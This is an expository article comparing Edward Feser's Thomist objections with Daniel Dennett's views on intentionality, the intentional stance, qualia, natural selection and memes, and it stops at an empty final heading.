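# Edward Feser's disagreements with Daniel Dennett on intentionality and consciousness

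## What Dennett held and where Feser starts

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who spent most of his career explaining how minds could arise from mindless matter. Edward Feser, an American philosopher in the tradition of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, has argued since 2005 that such explanations fail. He disagrees with Dennett about intentionality, the property a thought has of being about something, and about consciousness, especially the way experiences feel to the person who has them.

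Dennett received his doctorate from Oxford in 1965 and, as Daily Nous reported, held a post at Tufts University for nearly all his career. He died on April 19, 2024; the university's notice, *Remembering Daniel C. Dennett, University and Fletcher Professor of Philosophy Emeritus*, gave his age as 82. The public knew him partly as one of the "Four Horsemen" of the New Atheism. Feser teaches at Pasadena City College in California. He grew up Catholic, was an atheist for roughly the 1990s, and returned to the Church by the end of 2001. His disagreement with materialism began before that return. He writes in *The Road from Atheism* that in the late 1990s he was still a naturalist, someone who holds that nature is all there is, but the philosopher John Searle and others had already convinced him that the existing versions of materialism did not work.

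### Original and derived intentionality

*Intentionality* (1987), an encyclopedia entry by Dennett and Haugeland, briefly defines intentionality as aboutness. A belief can be about an iceberg, which is not itself about anything. The word comes from the Latin for pointing or aiming, and it covers much more than intending to act: hopes, fears, perceptions and dreams all have intentionality. It is unusual for a relation. People can believe in Poseidon, even though he does not exist. And if Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but a man who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that only mental things have intentionality and that no physical thing could, which would mean that the mind is not physical.

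Sentences and pictures are about things too, but philosophers usually distinguish their intentionality from that of minds. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate, so their intentionality is derived. The beliefs themselves don't seem to get their intentionality this way, since nobody uses a mind to mean something, and so many philosophers credit minds with original (or intrinsic) intentionality. In *Philosophy of Mind*, Feser (2005) takes the distinction from Searle, along with a third category, "as-if" intentionality, for things that merely behave as though they had aims, such as river water that moves as if it wanted to reach the sea.

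Dennett rejected the distinction between the kind of meaning thoughts have and the kind ink marks have. His example is a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a certain physical state, which its owners take to mean "a quarter is here". Some metal slugs also produce the state, and the owners count those cases as mistakes. Dennett then imagines the machine shipped to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa coin matched the US quarter in weight, size and metal, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The machine works exactly as before, but in Panama its state means that a balboa has arrived, and a US quarter counts as a slug. On Dennett's view, the state's meaning depends on what the machine is there for. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it because it could detect balboas, it is a balboa detector from the first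 coin on, whereas its first response means nothing if it arrived by accident.

Few philosophers would object to any of this when it is said of a machine, but Dennett applied the same rule to people. Searle, Jerry Fodor, Saul Kripke and others hold that there is always a fact about what a person really means, whether or not any observer could discover it. Dennett denied that there is any such deeper fact, and held that human intentionality is derived as well. He said that if you memorise a shopping list instead of writing it down, the meaning of the memory is derived, just as the meaning of a written list would be.

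### The three stances

If no deeper fact makes a state a belief, belief needs another account, and Dennett's starts from prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer and described three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, one predicts the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, an opponent could trace the input energy through every circuit until the machine printed its move, but Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor". The physical stance is useful mainly when something breaks. For example, one can predict that nothing will happen when you type because the computer isn't plugged in.

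Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that each part will do its job. Anyone who knows a chess program can work out its reply to a given move by following its instructions. People make most predictions about everyday devices this way, for example that a typewriter bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. These predictions fail if the device malfunctions.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still hope to predict the computer's moves by treating it as a rational player. This means attributing goals to it (checkmate, winning pieces) and information about the board, then asking which move would be most rational given the rules. This approach, called the intentional stance, assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a flaw in the program can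 make the prediction wrong even when nothing has broken.

Dennett thought it misplaced to doubt whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs and desires. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behavior we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the calculation comes out the same whether we call these "beliefs" or "Intentional whatnots". The choice of stance is pragmatic, so a repairman can look at the same computer from the physical stance without contradicting the chess player. Dennett called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" and did not put it on a level with a person's. But he thought we use the same strategy when we expect a mouse to avoid the hole where it sees a cat and go to the one with the cheese, and when we deal with each other.

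Dennett acknowledged that the intentional stance can reliably predict what people do without explaining how they do it. He predicted, for example, that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He also wrote that any theory that refers to "signals" or "messages" in the brain takes out a "loan of intelligence", because it assumes something able to read them. The theorist then has to replace each reader with simpler mechanisms until no reader remains. Dennett did this by explaining intelligence through design, and design through natural selection. Critics including Feser charge that Dennett's account of intentionality is circular, because only a mind can take a stance.

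### Natural selection as the source of design

In the 1971 paper, Dennett justifies using the intentional stance by appealing to natural selection, which supplies the good design that the stance assumes. Suppose travelers reach a distant planet and find creatures unlike any on Earth. If those creatures evolved, the travelers can expect them to respond to common events in ways that suit their needs, and can begin ascribing beliefs and desires to them at once.

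Dennett later made selection the basis of much more. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he described mindless molecular machinery as "the ultimate basis of all agency, and hence meaning, and hence consciousness". A Public Discourse review of his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, by a critic who prefers Aquinas, quotes that passage and explains two of Dennett's terms. A "skyhook" is an explanation that starts with a mind, such as a designer of living things, while a "crane" is a process that builds complex things up from simpler ones. Dennett accepted only cranes, and held that they had produced human designers too.

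Dennett called what selection produces "competence without comprehension". Termites in Australia build castles that look remarkably like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. There are reasons for a castle's shape, but no termite knows them and no architect drew up a plan. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". Gaudí did have reasons in mind, but Dennett held that Gaudí's ability to have them came from neurons that understand nothing, after a long history of genetic and cultural evolution in which language played a large part. He said that Darwin had "naturalized" teleology, or directedness towards an end, rather than eliminated it.

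### Qualia and the user-illusion

Consciousness looks harder to treat this way, because it seems that a creature might have every competence and still feel nothing. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of milk or the look of a blue sky, "qualia". Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, declared that there are none. The title comes from a joke dictionary that defines "to quine" as to deny resolutely the existence of something real or important.

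Dennett denied that qualia exist, but he granted that conscious experience is real and has properties, which make it an experience of one thing rather than another. He rejected the special features that philosophers traditionally give to those properties. On the traditional view, qualia are ineffable (no description can convey them), intrinsic (they do not consist in relations to anything else), private, and directly known to the person who has them. One of his illustrations is a wine-tasting machine that analyses a sample and prints "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot". Anyone who feels sure that such a machine must lack something, however well it tells wines apart, believes in qualia in the sense that Dennett rejected.

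Dennett used another thought experiment to challenge the idea that we know our own qualia directly. You wake to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow, and learn that a surgeon has tampered with your brain overnight. The surgeon might have crossed the pathways from your eyes, which would invert your color qualia. Or the surgeon might have altered only the links to memory, so that your color qualia are the same as before and seem wrong only by comparison with what you remember. Either operation would astonish you in the same way, so you could not tell by introspection alone whether your qualia had changed. Dennett concluded that the notion of qualia is too confused to keep, as biologists had found with *élan vital*, the supposed special force in living things.

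Dennett replaced qualia with the idea of a user-illusion. A person who drags a file to a trash icon has a simple, useful picture of what the computer is doing and doesn't need to know anything about the circuits. In his 2017 book, as quoted in Public Discourse, Dennett called our everyday picture of ourselves and the world "a particularly effective user-illusion" that helps organisms get through life. An obvious worry is that an illusion seems to need someone conscious to experience it. Dennett's claim was about what consciousness is like behind the display, and he still held that evolution had produced something real there.

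### Feser's starting point

Feser traces the mind-body problem to the seventeenth century. In his account, the founders of modern science explained physical things by removing from them whatever depended on a conscious point of view. They treated heat in the world as molecular motion and placed the feeling of heat in the mind. The purposes of bodily organs came to look like something we project onto them. This left matter without purpose, meaning or consciousness. René Descartes concluded that the mind must be a separate, non-physical substance, but then could not easily explain how it moves the body. Materialists concluded that the mind must be a complicated arrangement of this same matter. Feser argues that both sides created the mind-body problem by defining matter this way, and that a materialist who explains the mind in such terms will always leave it out.

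Feser's remedy is to return to Aristotle's philosophy of nature, as Aquinas developed it. On this view, called hylomorphism, every physical thing is matter organized by a form, and a full explanation includes four causes. A heart has a material cause (its tissue), a formal cause (its organization), an efficient cause (the process that produced it) and a final cause (what it is for, pumping blood). Modern thinkers kept versions of the material and efficient causes and dropped the other two. Feser (2009) wrote that if nature shows final causality "from top to bottom", human intentionality is no longer an anomaly that philosophers must fit in or eliminate, since it is one case of directedness among many. Dennett also accepted that organs are for something, but he thought that selection accounts for such purposes. Feser takes directedness to be a basic feature of natural things that no history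 of selection could produce.

According to Closer To Truth's *Feser’s Neo-Thomistic, Neo-Aristotelian, Common-Sense Dualism*, Feser also holds that felt qualities such as color and sound belong to external objects as truly as size and shape do. This makes his attitude to qualia unusual among Dennett's opponents. In a post that Sci Phi Journal's *Edward Feser on the Mind and the Body* quotes at length, he says that materialists cannot explain qualia because they have defined matter as purely quantitative, so anything qualitative counts as immaterial. He thinks the familiar arguments from qualia damage materialism but do not show where the distinction between body and soul lies.

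Thomists draw that line between sensation and intellect. They use "soul" for the form of any living thing. A plant's soul gives it nutrition, growth and reproduction, and an animal's adds perception, appetite and movement. None of these powers requires anything that could exist apart from a body, even when a dog sees or feels pain. Human beings also have intellect, the power to form abstract concepts such as triangularity, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. Thomists hold that no bodily organ can do this, and that the human soul can therefore survive death, though only as an incomplete remnant of the person. They sometimes call perception "immaterial" too, but Feser warns that Aristotle and Aquinas did not use words like "material" in the modern sense.

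Most of this position already appears in Feser's 2005 book, *Philosophy of Mind*, but he doesn't fully endorse it there. The book is a beginner's guide that opens with Descartes's doubts about the senses and presents the Thomist position in the last chapter. In that chapter, Feser blames mechanism for the mind-body problem, describes sensation as a bodily process and intellect as an immaterial one, and calls Thomistic dualism "well worth the consideration" of philosophers. He also admits that its defenders still have to argue for the reality of forms, explain how one kind of form could outlast its matter, and reinterpret modern science. They must appeal to God to account for the origin of rational souls. In a 2006 postscript, he states his commitment to final causes more firmly. Feser (2008) still found the book "a tad too Cartesian" and said he would now make it more thoroughly Aristotelian.

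The change affects one of the book's main arguments. Feser argues there that nothing physical could have meaning of its own, because ink marks, sound waves and brain processes all consist of meaningless parts. This premise relies on Descartes' conception of matter. A philosopher who finds directedness throughout nature cannot use it in that form, because on his view physical things do point beyond themselves. The same chapter also argues from abstract concepts and formal reasoning, and those arguments fit much better with the Thomist claim that intellect in particular cannot come from matter.

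### Whether Dennett replied

No direct reply by Dennett to Feser has turned up, though one may exist. Dennett did answer other Catholic critics, and in Philosophy Now he complained that one of them, Father McGavin, had played the "mystery" card, which naturalistic explanation never allows. That exchange is little help here because it was about religion, and Feser's case against materialism rests on argument, not on appeals to mystery. The replies offered to Feser on Dennett's behalf come from Dennett's answers to critics with similar objections, above all defenders of original intentionality such as Searle. They fit closely where Feser borrows from Searle, as he does on ink marks and meaning, but less well where he relies on final causes, which Searle, a naturalist, never asked Dennett to accept.

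## 2005 to 2013: whether meaning can come from a stance or from natural selection

Between 2005 and 2013, Feser made two arguments that bear on Dennett's account of meaning. He argued that acts of interpretation cannot explain thought, because interpreting something already requires thought. He also argued that natural selection cannot explain it either, because biologists who speak of functions already assume directedness in nature.

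### The circularity objection

Feser made the core of the first argument in a reply to the biologist Jerry Coyne, not to Dennett. Coyne had written that meaning was no problem for him because our "brain-modules" have evolved to make sense of what we take in. In *Coyne on intentionality*, Feser (2011) replied that making sense of something means applying concepts to it and affirming propositions about it, which already requires intentionality. If each module makes sense of its surroundings, Coyne has explained our understanding by attributing understanding to parts of the brain. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the little man in the head who would need a mind of his own. If only the whole brain makes sense of things, Coyne has restated what he set out to explain. Feser added that appealing to "information" does not help, because information in the everyday sense is already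 about something, and Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information deals with sending messages, not with how they come to mean anything. Feser referred readers to chapter 7 of *Philosophy of Mind* for an introduction to the problem.

Turned against the intentional stance, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A system has beliefs and desires because someone finds it useful to treat it as a rational agent.
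2. To treat a system as a rational agent, a person must think of it as believing some things and wanting others.
3. That thought is about the system, so it has intentionality.
4. If the thought has intentionality only because a further interpreter usefully treats the thinker as rational, then the further interpreter's thoughts need the same explanation, and so on without end.
5. Some intentionality must therefore exist before anyone takes a stance, and the intentional stance cannot explain where it comes from.

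The same problem arises if two people interpret each other or if one person interprets himself, because an interpreter would need thoughts in order to start.

Whether the objection succeeds depends mostly on whether Dennett held the view in the first step, and he gave readers some reason to think he did. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett describes an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although we cannot do without talk of them in practice. If that is literally true, nobody has the beliefs that taking a stance requires. Even a sympathetic critic, Jonathan Bennett, objected in *Comments on Dennett from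 a Cautious Ally* to the idea that intentionality is rooted in a stance we are free to adopt or not.

### Dennett's reply: the patterns are there anyway

Dennett admitted that his way of presenting the view had sometimes invited this reading, and he tried to discourage it in *True Believers* (1981). People are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, he wrote, but whether it would succeed if they did is a perfectly objective matter. On his account, a believer is any system whose behavior the stance would predict reliably and in great volume. A lectern does not qualify. One could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there, but we already knew it would stay put, so the stance adds no predictive power.

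Robert Nozick had suggested a harder case, in which Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do, particle by particle, without ever thinking of us as having minds. Dennett replied that they would still be missing something. They could foresee the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But many different movements by different people would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these have in common. Dennett then imagined a Martian and a human competing to make predictions. Both hear Mrs. Gardner say on the phone that her husband may bring his boss home to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision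 on the way, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave an exact test for when a pattern is real. Borrowing Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, he held that a series of *n* bits has a pattern if and only if some description reproduces it exactly in fewer than *n* bits. His example is a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black squares, and a program then scatters random errors over the picture. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits if the errors are rare, but with enough errors the list of exceptions becomes as long as the picture, and there is no longer a pattern. Naming the picture "F" would not count as a shorter description, because a scheme with a name for every possible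 picture of 900 dots needs names up to 900 bits long. The shorter description must exist, but it doesn't matter "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Dennett used John Conway's Game of Life to argue from simple patterns of dots to minds. The game is a grid of square cells that switch on and off in steps. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbors are on, comes on or remains on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off. This rule is the only physics in the game's world, yet a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess against itself. A spectator could predict what the grid will do by applying the rule to a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move. Thinking about chess is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but a person can do it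 in his head. Dennett thought that this kind of shortcut saves just as much work in ordinary life. We know that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, and nobody could work this out by tracing photons from the brick to his eye and signals through his nerves.

If this is right, the first step of the circularity objection misstates Dennett's view. On this reading, a system has beliefs because its behavior has a certain pattern, which it would have even if nobody observed it. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) described a system's beliefs and desires as those that an ideal observer with a God's-eye view would attribute to it, and no such observer has to exist. The regress also does not start, because the interpreter's own beliefs consist in the pattern of the interpreter's behavior and do not depend on a further interpreter. Dennett therefore has a good answer to the objection in its numbered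 form.

### What the reply leaves unanswered

Dennett still gave observers a role. In *Real Patterns* he wrote that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and he called this link to observers "loose but unbreakable". The link matters when interpretations conflict. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a workable account of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that if both accounts do equally well in the long run, no deeper fact determines which one describes her real beliefs, and the choice between them is up to the observer.

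Choosing involves having something in mind, so here the critic can ask again where the observer's intentionality comes from. Dennett could answer that in such a case there is no further fact about Ella for the choice to create. He also thought that the problem hardly arises in practice for creatures as complicated as people. Even so, readers, including Millhouse (2021), have found it unclear how real he took beliefs to be. Millhouse proposed a stricter test based on how short a program could translate the states of a physical system into the pattern it supposedly contains.

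A more serious difficulty is that compression alone does not make a pattern mental. The black squares compress very well but have no beliefs. The efficient description of Ella mentions beliefs about lobsters, but this leaves open what makes any of her states about lobsters. Dennett's answer in *True Believers* begins with a thermostat. Its states concern a boiler only because someone has attached it to one, and the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear, some geography (so that it can infer cold from being told it is in Winnipeg in December), and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the device fits fewer situations other than its own. Eventually we can't imagine anywhere else that it would work, and Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat and about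 this room, though he finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins.

This explains why one interpretation of a complex system fits better than its rivals. Feser's intuition is that even a very close fit isn't enough for aboutness. A key may fit only one lock in the world without being about that lock. Dennett could reply that a key does nothing with its shape, whereas the improved thermostat's states lead to further states and guide what it does next. He held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. *Real Patterns* gives strong reasons to think that talk of belief tracks something real, which Feser doesn't need to deny, but it doesn't establish that there is nothing more to believing.

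### The two-bitser

Dennett used the vending machine that moves to Panama to challenge the idea of something more. He called it a two-bitser, after "two bits", an American term for a quarter. If its coin-accepting state meant whatever causes it, the machine could never make a mistake, because anything that produced the state, including a slug, would be part of what the state means. Dennett held that some cases count as errors only because of the shared intentions of the machine's designers, builders, owners and users.

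Critics complained that a coin detector is a poor example of a thing with beliefs. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) said he chose a poor example deliberately, because he wanted a mechanism so simple that everyone would agree nothing deeper settles what its states mean. He then challenged those who believe in deeper facts about human meaning to identify the feature of people that makes different principles apply to them.

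Dennett's human example is a tribe whose members say "glug" when they meet an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. So far the gas has always been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call it glug too. They are wrong if the word means methane and right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, and nothing they have said or done before favors either reading. Chemistry does not settle it, since methane and gaseous hydrocarbon are presumably both natural kinds. Dennett concluded that until someone teaches the tribe more chemistry, there may be no fact about which of the two they believe is present. He saw questions about what an organ is for as closely related to questions about meaning, and held that when two accounts of an organ's function both have good support, there is no fact about which is correct.

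Feser can accept all of this about the machine, since everyone agrees that its meaning is derived. He disagrees with Dennett about people, and he later used Kripke's example of addition to argue that human thoughts can have a definite meaning that no physical facts determine. The comparison is also weak for a more immediate reason, because the two-bitser has users with purposes, while in the human case Dennett puts natural selection in their place. Natural selection has no intentions, so his conclusion needs a kind of function that nobody intended.

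### Fodor's argument and Feser's dilemma

Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot supply functions of this kind. Suppose that the frogs in a pond live by snapping at small dark moving things, nearly all of which are flies. The frogs that snap at flies are the same frogs that snap at small dark moving things, so they leave the same number of offspring. A human breeder could select for fly-catching, because a breeder can have flies in mind. Natural selection just leaves more of the frogs that survive, and their survival fits either description. Biologists nevertheless say that a trait was selected *for* one thing rather than another.

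In *Mad dogs and eliminativists*, Feser (2013) endorses Fodor's conclusion that nobody can reduce "function" and "selection for" to terms that don't involve purpose. A biologist may answer that flies kept frogs alive because they were nourishing, not because they were dark, and that an experiment with dark pellets would confirm this. That reasonably explains why the behavior spread, but it is less help in deciding whether the frog's brain represents a fly, food or a dark speck, which an account of meaning needs to do.

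Feser then argues that if nothing in nature points to anything beyond itself, nothing in living things does either, including human thought. A naturalist must therefore either put directedness back into nature, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel has done, or deny that thoughts and words mean anything. In *Reading Rosenberg, Part V*, Feser (2011) also considers placing directedness outside nature, which he calls Descartes's position. He says that this abandons naturalism just as surely as a return to Aristotle does. The argument has an advantage over the one in *Philosophy of Mind* because it requires only Feser's opponent, not Feser himself, to believe that matter is without meaning.

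Feser had made a related point about genes in *The Last Superstition* (2008), his polemic against the New Atheists. In his summary, biologists say that genes carry information and contain programs, which conflicts with the official view that nature has no purposes. Searle had argued that whether something runs a program depends on who is interpreting it, so that under some interpretation the microscopic structure of his wall is running the word processor WordStar. Feser replies that anyone who insists that a cell or a brain really runs one program and not all the others must accept that its states "point" towards that program apart from anyone's interests. He regards this as final causality in Aristotle's sense.

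Dennett's test for patterns offers another way to reject the claim that the wall is running WordStar. That reading would predict nothing about what the wall does next, so it fails for the same reason as attributing beliefs to a lectern. Treating a gene as an instruction does make many successful predictions. Feser would still ask why one reading should be preferred to the others. If predictive success is a sufficient answer, biologists can speak of programs without appealing to Aristotle.

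### Rosenberg accepts elimination

Alex Rosenberg, an atheist philosopher of biology, uses Fodor's argument to deny that thoughts are about anything. Fodor had meant the argument to count against Darwinian theory. In an interview that Feser quotes, Rosenberg argues instead that because Darwin was right, and natural selection cannot produce states that represent things, brain states do not represent anything. In his earlier book *Darwinian Reductionism*, Rosenberg had considered a view much like Dennett's, on which human intentionality derives from evolution and is on a par with that of artifacts and genomes. He doubted that selection could produce original intentionality in the brain or anywhere else. He concluded that derived intentionality would then have no source, and that both kinds are illusions.

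Feser thinks a consistent naturalist must end up here, and he respects Rosenberg for seeing it. He also thinks the position refutes itself. Scientific theories are about the world, so if nothing is about anything, the eliminativist has also eliminated the science that was supposed to justify the view. The statement "there are no meanings" would itself be meaningless. Feser (2015) later argued more precisely that the eliminativist has to state the view without using any intentional notion, openly or covertly, and that nobody has done so. Rosenberg dismissed "puerile" versions of the self-refutation charge, but Feser notes that Rosenberg does not consider every version puerile.

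An eliminativist may use the vocabulary of belief to show that it breaks down, just as a mathematician may assume a claim to refute it. This justifies using the vocabulary in the argument, but not in the conclusion, which the eliminativist still asserts as true. Past failures to restate the theory without such vocabulary do not prove that this is impossible, but for now the eliminativist is asking others to believe a theory that has no place for belief or truth.

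### Why Dennett rejects the choice

Dennett met almost the same dilemma two decades before Feser's post. A commentator named Ringen told him to side either with neo-Darwinians, who would reduce or eliminate purpose, or with an Aristotelian view of purpose as real and irreducible. Dennett refused, saying that teleology is neither as illusory as the first party holds nor as real and irreducible as the second does. He argued that no system, human or otherwise, tracks reasons perfectly. Systems only approximate that ideal, some better than others, as real bearings approximate a frictionless one. Natural selection is a poor approximation because it can keep a good variation only if one happens to turn up. But some human engineers are dull and habit-bound and adopt whichever solution happens to occur to them, so Dennett saw a difference of degree between selection and engineering.

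In the same reply, Dennett rejected Ringen's claim that biologists can establish what a trait was selected for without treating evolution as if it had something in mind. He believed that evolutionary biology and psychology both rely on the intentional stance, and that there is "just one sort of explanation" in the two fields. He therefore agreed with Feser that talk of function is entirely purposive. Unlike Feser, he held that such talk is justified because it works.

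This again suggests circularity, since Dennett justified the stance by appealing to selection and now interprets selection from the stance. His account then depends on whether the patterns in *Real Patterns* are real enough to support both. Dennett thought they have causal powers. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what it means to passersby predicts the difference better than the color of its lettering. In a footnote, Dennett accepted a friend's remark that he was echoing Aristotle's complaint about predecessors who ignored final causes. He was equally unmoved by eliminativism. He thought it possible that neuroscience would describe people better than talk of beliefs does, and offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on it.

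His comparison with the frictionless bearing is less helpful than it looks, because a physicist can define zero friction in the same terms as ordinary friction, but nobody has defined perfect rationality without mentioning beliefs and reasons. An approximation to perfect rationality therefore does not explain beliefs in terms of anything simpler.

### Replies from Feser's critics

Some of Feser's critics offered no argument, such as the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit, whom Feser (2013) quotes as calling it "nonsense" to say that thoughts have inherent meaning and brain processes do not. Readers of Feser's blog did offer arguments. Under the post about Coyne, one described a bacterium whose receptors detect nutrients and set off chemical changes that move it towards them. The reader suggested that this movement is already about nutrients in a primitive way, and that human intentionality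 could grow by degrees from trillions of cells like this. Another commenter asked why a naturalist should say that the mechanism *functions* to bring the bacterium to its food, when it is simpler to say that it *leads* there, as with any other physical process.

A reader of *Mad dogs and eliminativists* challenged the first step of the dilemma. He wrote that selection can produce purposive systems whether or not purpose is built into nature, and that Feser's inference from nature in general to organisms in particular should convince nobody. A defender of Feser compared this to pouring water from an empty pitcher. The critic asked whether chairs, cows and hamburgers must also have been built into the foundations of the cosmos. He has a point, because wholes often have features that their parts lack. Rosenberg's own example is water, which is wet although no single molecule is. But we can explain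 wetness by how molecules interact, and Feser argues that no one has explained directedness that way without assuming it. A naturalist would have to do so for a case like the bacterium, where the two sides describe the same chemistry but disagree about whether "function" adds anything to it.

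## Feser's review of Dennett's 2017 book: design, memes and consciousness

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett traces a continuous development from bacteria to human composers, with no mind guiding it at the start. Feser reviewed the book in the Claremont Review of Books, an American conservative quarterly, and accepted almost nothing in it. He compares Dennett to someone who gets blood from a stone by redefining "blood" as a variety of stone. Dennett seems not to have answered him. The Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts, which Dennett directed, lists more than forty reviews and discussions of the book on its website, but not Feser's.

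### Design without a designer

Dennett writes throughout the book that evolution "designed" various things. Feser takes this as a metaphor, like saying that water "wants" something, because evolution is an impersonal process. The metaphor would be harmless if nothing depended on it, but Dennett also models the mind on a computer. Computers exist because people designed them, so Feser infers that the computer model cannot explain where minds come from unless something designed the human "computer" too. Dennett says evolution designed it, and Feser replies that a merely metaphorical designer could not have done so.

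Dennett would deny that he is speaking in metaphor. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, explains that Dennett saw design everywhere in living things, from the genetic code to the human visual system. As with the termites' castles, there are reasons for how the parts fit together, whether or not anyone had them in mind. An engineer who studies a bird's wing learns about flight, although nobody drew up plans for it.

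Feser's argument about computers also confuses how a thing came to exist with how it works. People make pumps, yet a physiologist can explain the heart as a pump without supposing that anyone made it. Dennett drew on the computing pioneer Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what it is doing. If brains work in a similar way, comparing them to computers explains some of what they do, whatever their origin. The objection therefore fails in this form. It would be stronger if Feser added Searle's point about programs and interpreters, because then computation itself would presuppose a mind. He used that point in *The Last Superstition* but not in the review.

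Feser also argues from a premise that both he and Dennett rejected. In the review, he holds Dennett to a common reading of Darwin, on which purpose disappears from nature.

### Memes and the minds that carry them

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for an item of culture, such as an idea, a phrase or a habit, that passes from person to person much as a gene passes from parent to offspring. Dennett's favorite examples are words, which he compared to viruses because a virus needs a host to reproduce and dies out if it never reaches another. On his account, words "invaded" our ancestors' brains, some reproduced better than others, and human thought eventually resulted.

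Feser objects that Dennett has the order backwards, because there must be minds before there can be words. A word, he argues, is a sound or a set of ink marks that people use by convention to mean something, and without the convention it would have no more meaning than a splotch of oil. David Bentley Hart, an Eastern Orthodox philosopher and theologian, makes the same objection in *The Illusionist*, a review in The New Atlantis. Hart says that words spread because people intentionally adopt and use them, and that memes would be products of the mental powers they are supposed to create.

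This objection would refute the claim that words created minds out of nothing, but Dennett's claim is more modest. According to Nagel, Dennett suggested that language may have begun when sounds became attached, without any plan, to thoughts that animals already had. Brains and culture then changed each other over roughly the past 50,000 years. Early signals do not need a convention in Feser's sense. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, presumably without having agreed on them, and children learn their first language without knowing how it works. Simple minds could therefore have produced simple signals, which made somewhat better minds possible, and so on. Nagel, who rejects Dennett's view of consciousness, considers this account of language plausible and the concept of memes useful.

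Hart does not think small steps can help. He argues that every known language has a full grammar, that nobody has managed to describe a simpler "proto-language" without secretly relying on a complete one, and that an accidental association between a sound and a thing is not yet a sign. On the missing intermediates, a commenter on the blog Crooked Timber reasonably replied that bones do not show how well a creature could talk, and that creatures with full language have probably outcompeted those with less. The gap between an association and a concept is harder to close. A vervet's call sends other monkeys up a tree, but it does not let them consider whether all leopards have spots, an ability Thomists attribute to the intellect.

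Dennett's reply also limits what memes can explain. If animals had thoughts before there were words, memes cannot be what first made thoughts about things, so he has to rely on his older account of beliefs as patterns in behavior to explain that. The theory of memes also has scientific problems. One otherwise interested reviewer, in *Mental Evolution* (2017), complained that Dennett lets nearly every interesting feature of natural selection vary when he applies it to culture, which sometimes makes it hard to tell what the theory predicts.

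### Survival and truth

Feser says that if comforting falsehoods and bad arguments had helped our ancestors survive, natural selection would have kept them, and they would seem as right to us as truths and good arguments do. He concludes that if Dennett is right about the origin of human thought, we have no reason to trust any of it, including Dennett's theory. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Alvin Plantinga, a Protestant philosopher, and does not depend on Aquinas.

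Dennett had an answer long before the review. In *Intentional Systems* he argued that the ability to form beliefs would help a creature survive only if the beliefs were mostly true. A monkey that believes a tree is empty when there is a leopard in it will leave few descendants. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), he and the psychologist Ryan McKay later looked for exceptions, asking whether selection had ever favored false beliefs for their own sake. Of the kinds they surveyed, they found only "positive illusions" convincing, such as thinking somewhat too well of oneself.

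To show that we have no reason to trust our thinking, Feser needs it to be true that, on a wide range of subjects, false beliefs could have helped our ancestors survive as well as true ones. He does not argue for this in the review. It is implausible for beliefs about predators, food and other people, but more plausible for beliefs about metaphysics, where mistakes would not have harmed our ancestors. Dennett can reply that people have since invented measurement, proof and public criticism, which let us catch mistakes we would miss by instinct.

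Memes make Dennett's position harder to defend, because what is good for a meme may be bad for its host. A rumor can spread because it is exciting and still harm everyone who believes it, so the leopard example does not help with ideas that reached us by outcompeting other ideas. Dennett held that the latest stage of cultural evolution includes deliberate design by people who understand what they are doing, and such people can drop an idea because it failed a test. Feser could ask why we should trust them to recognize a failed test. But anyone who defends human reason, including Feser, has to use it, so this problem is not specific to Dennett. Dennett's theory does not guarantee that we reason well, but that is a much weaker conclusion than the one Feser claims.

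### Who has the illusion

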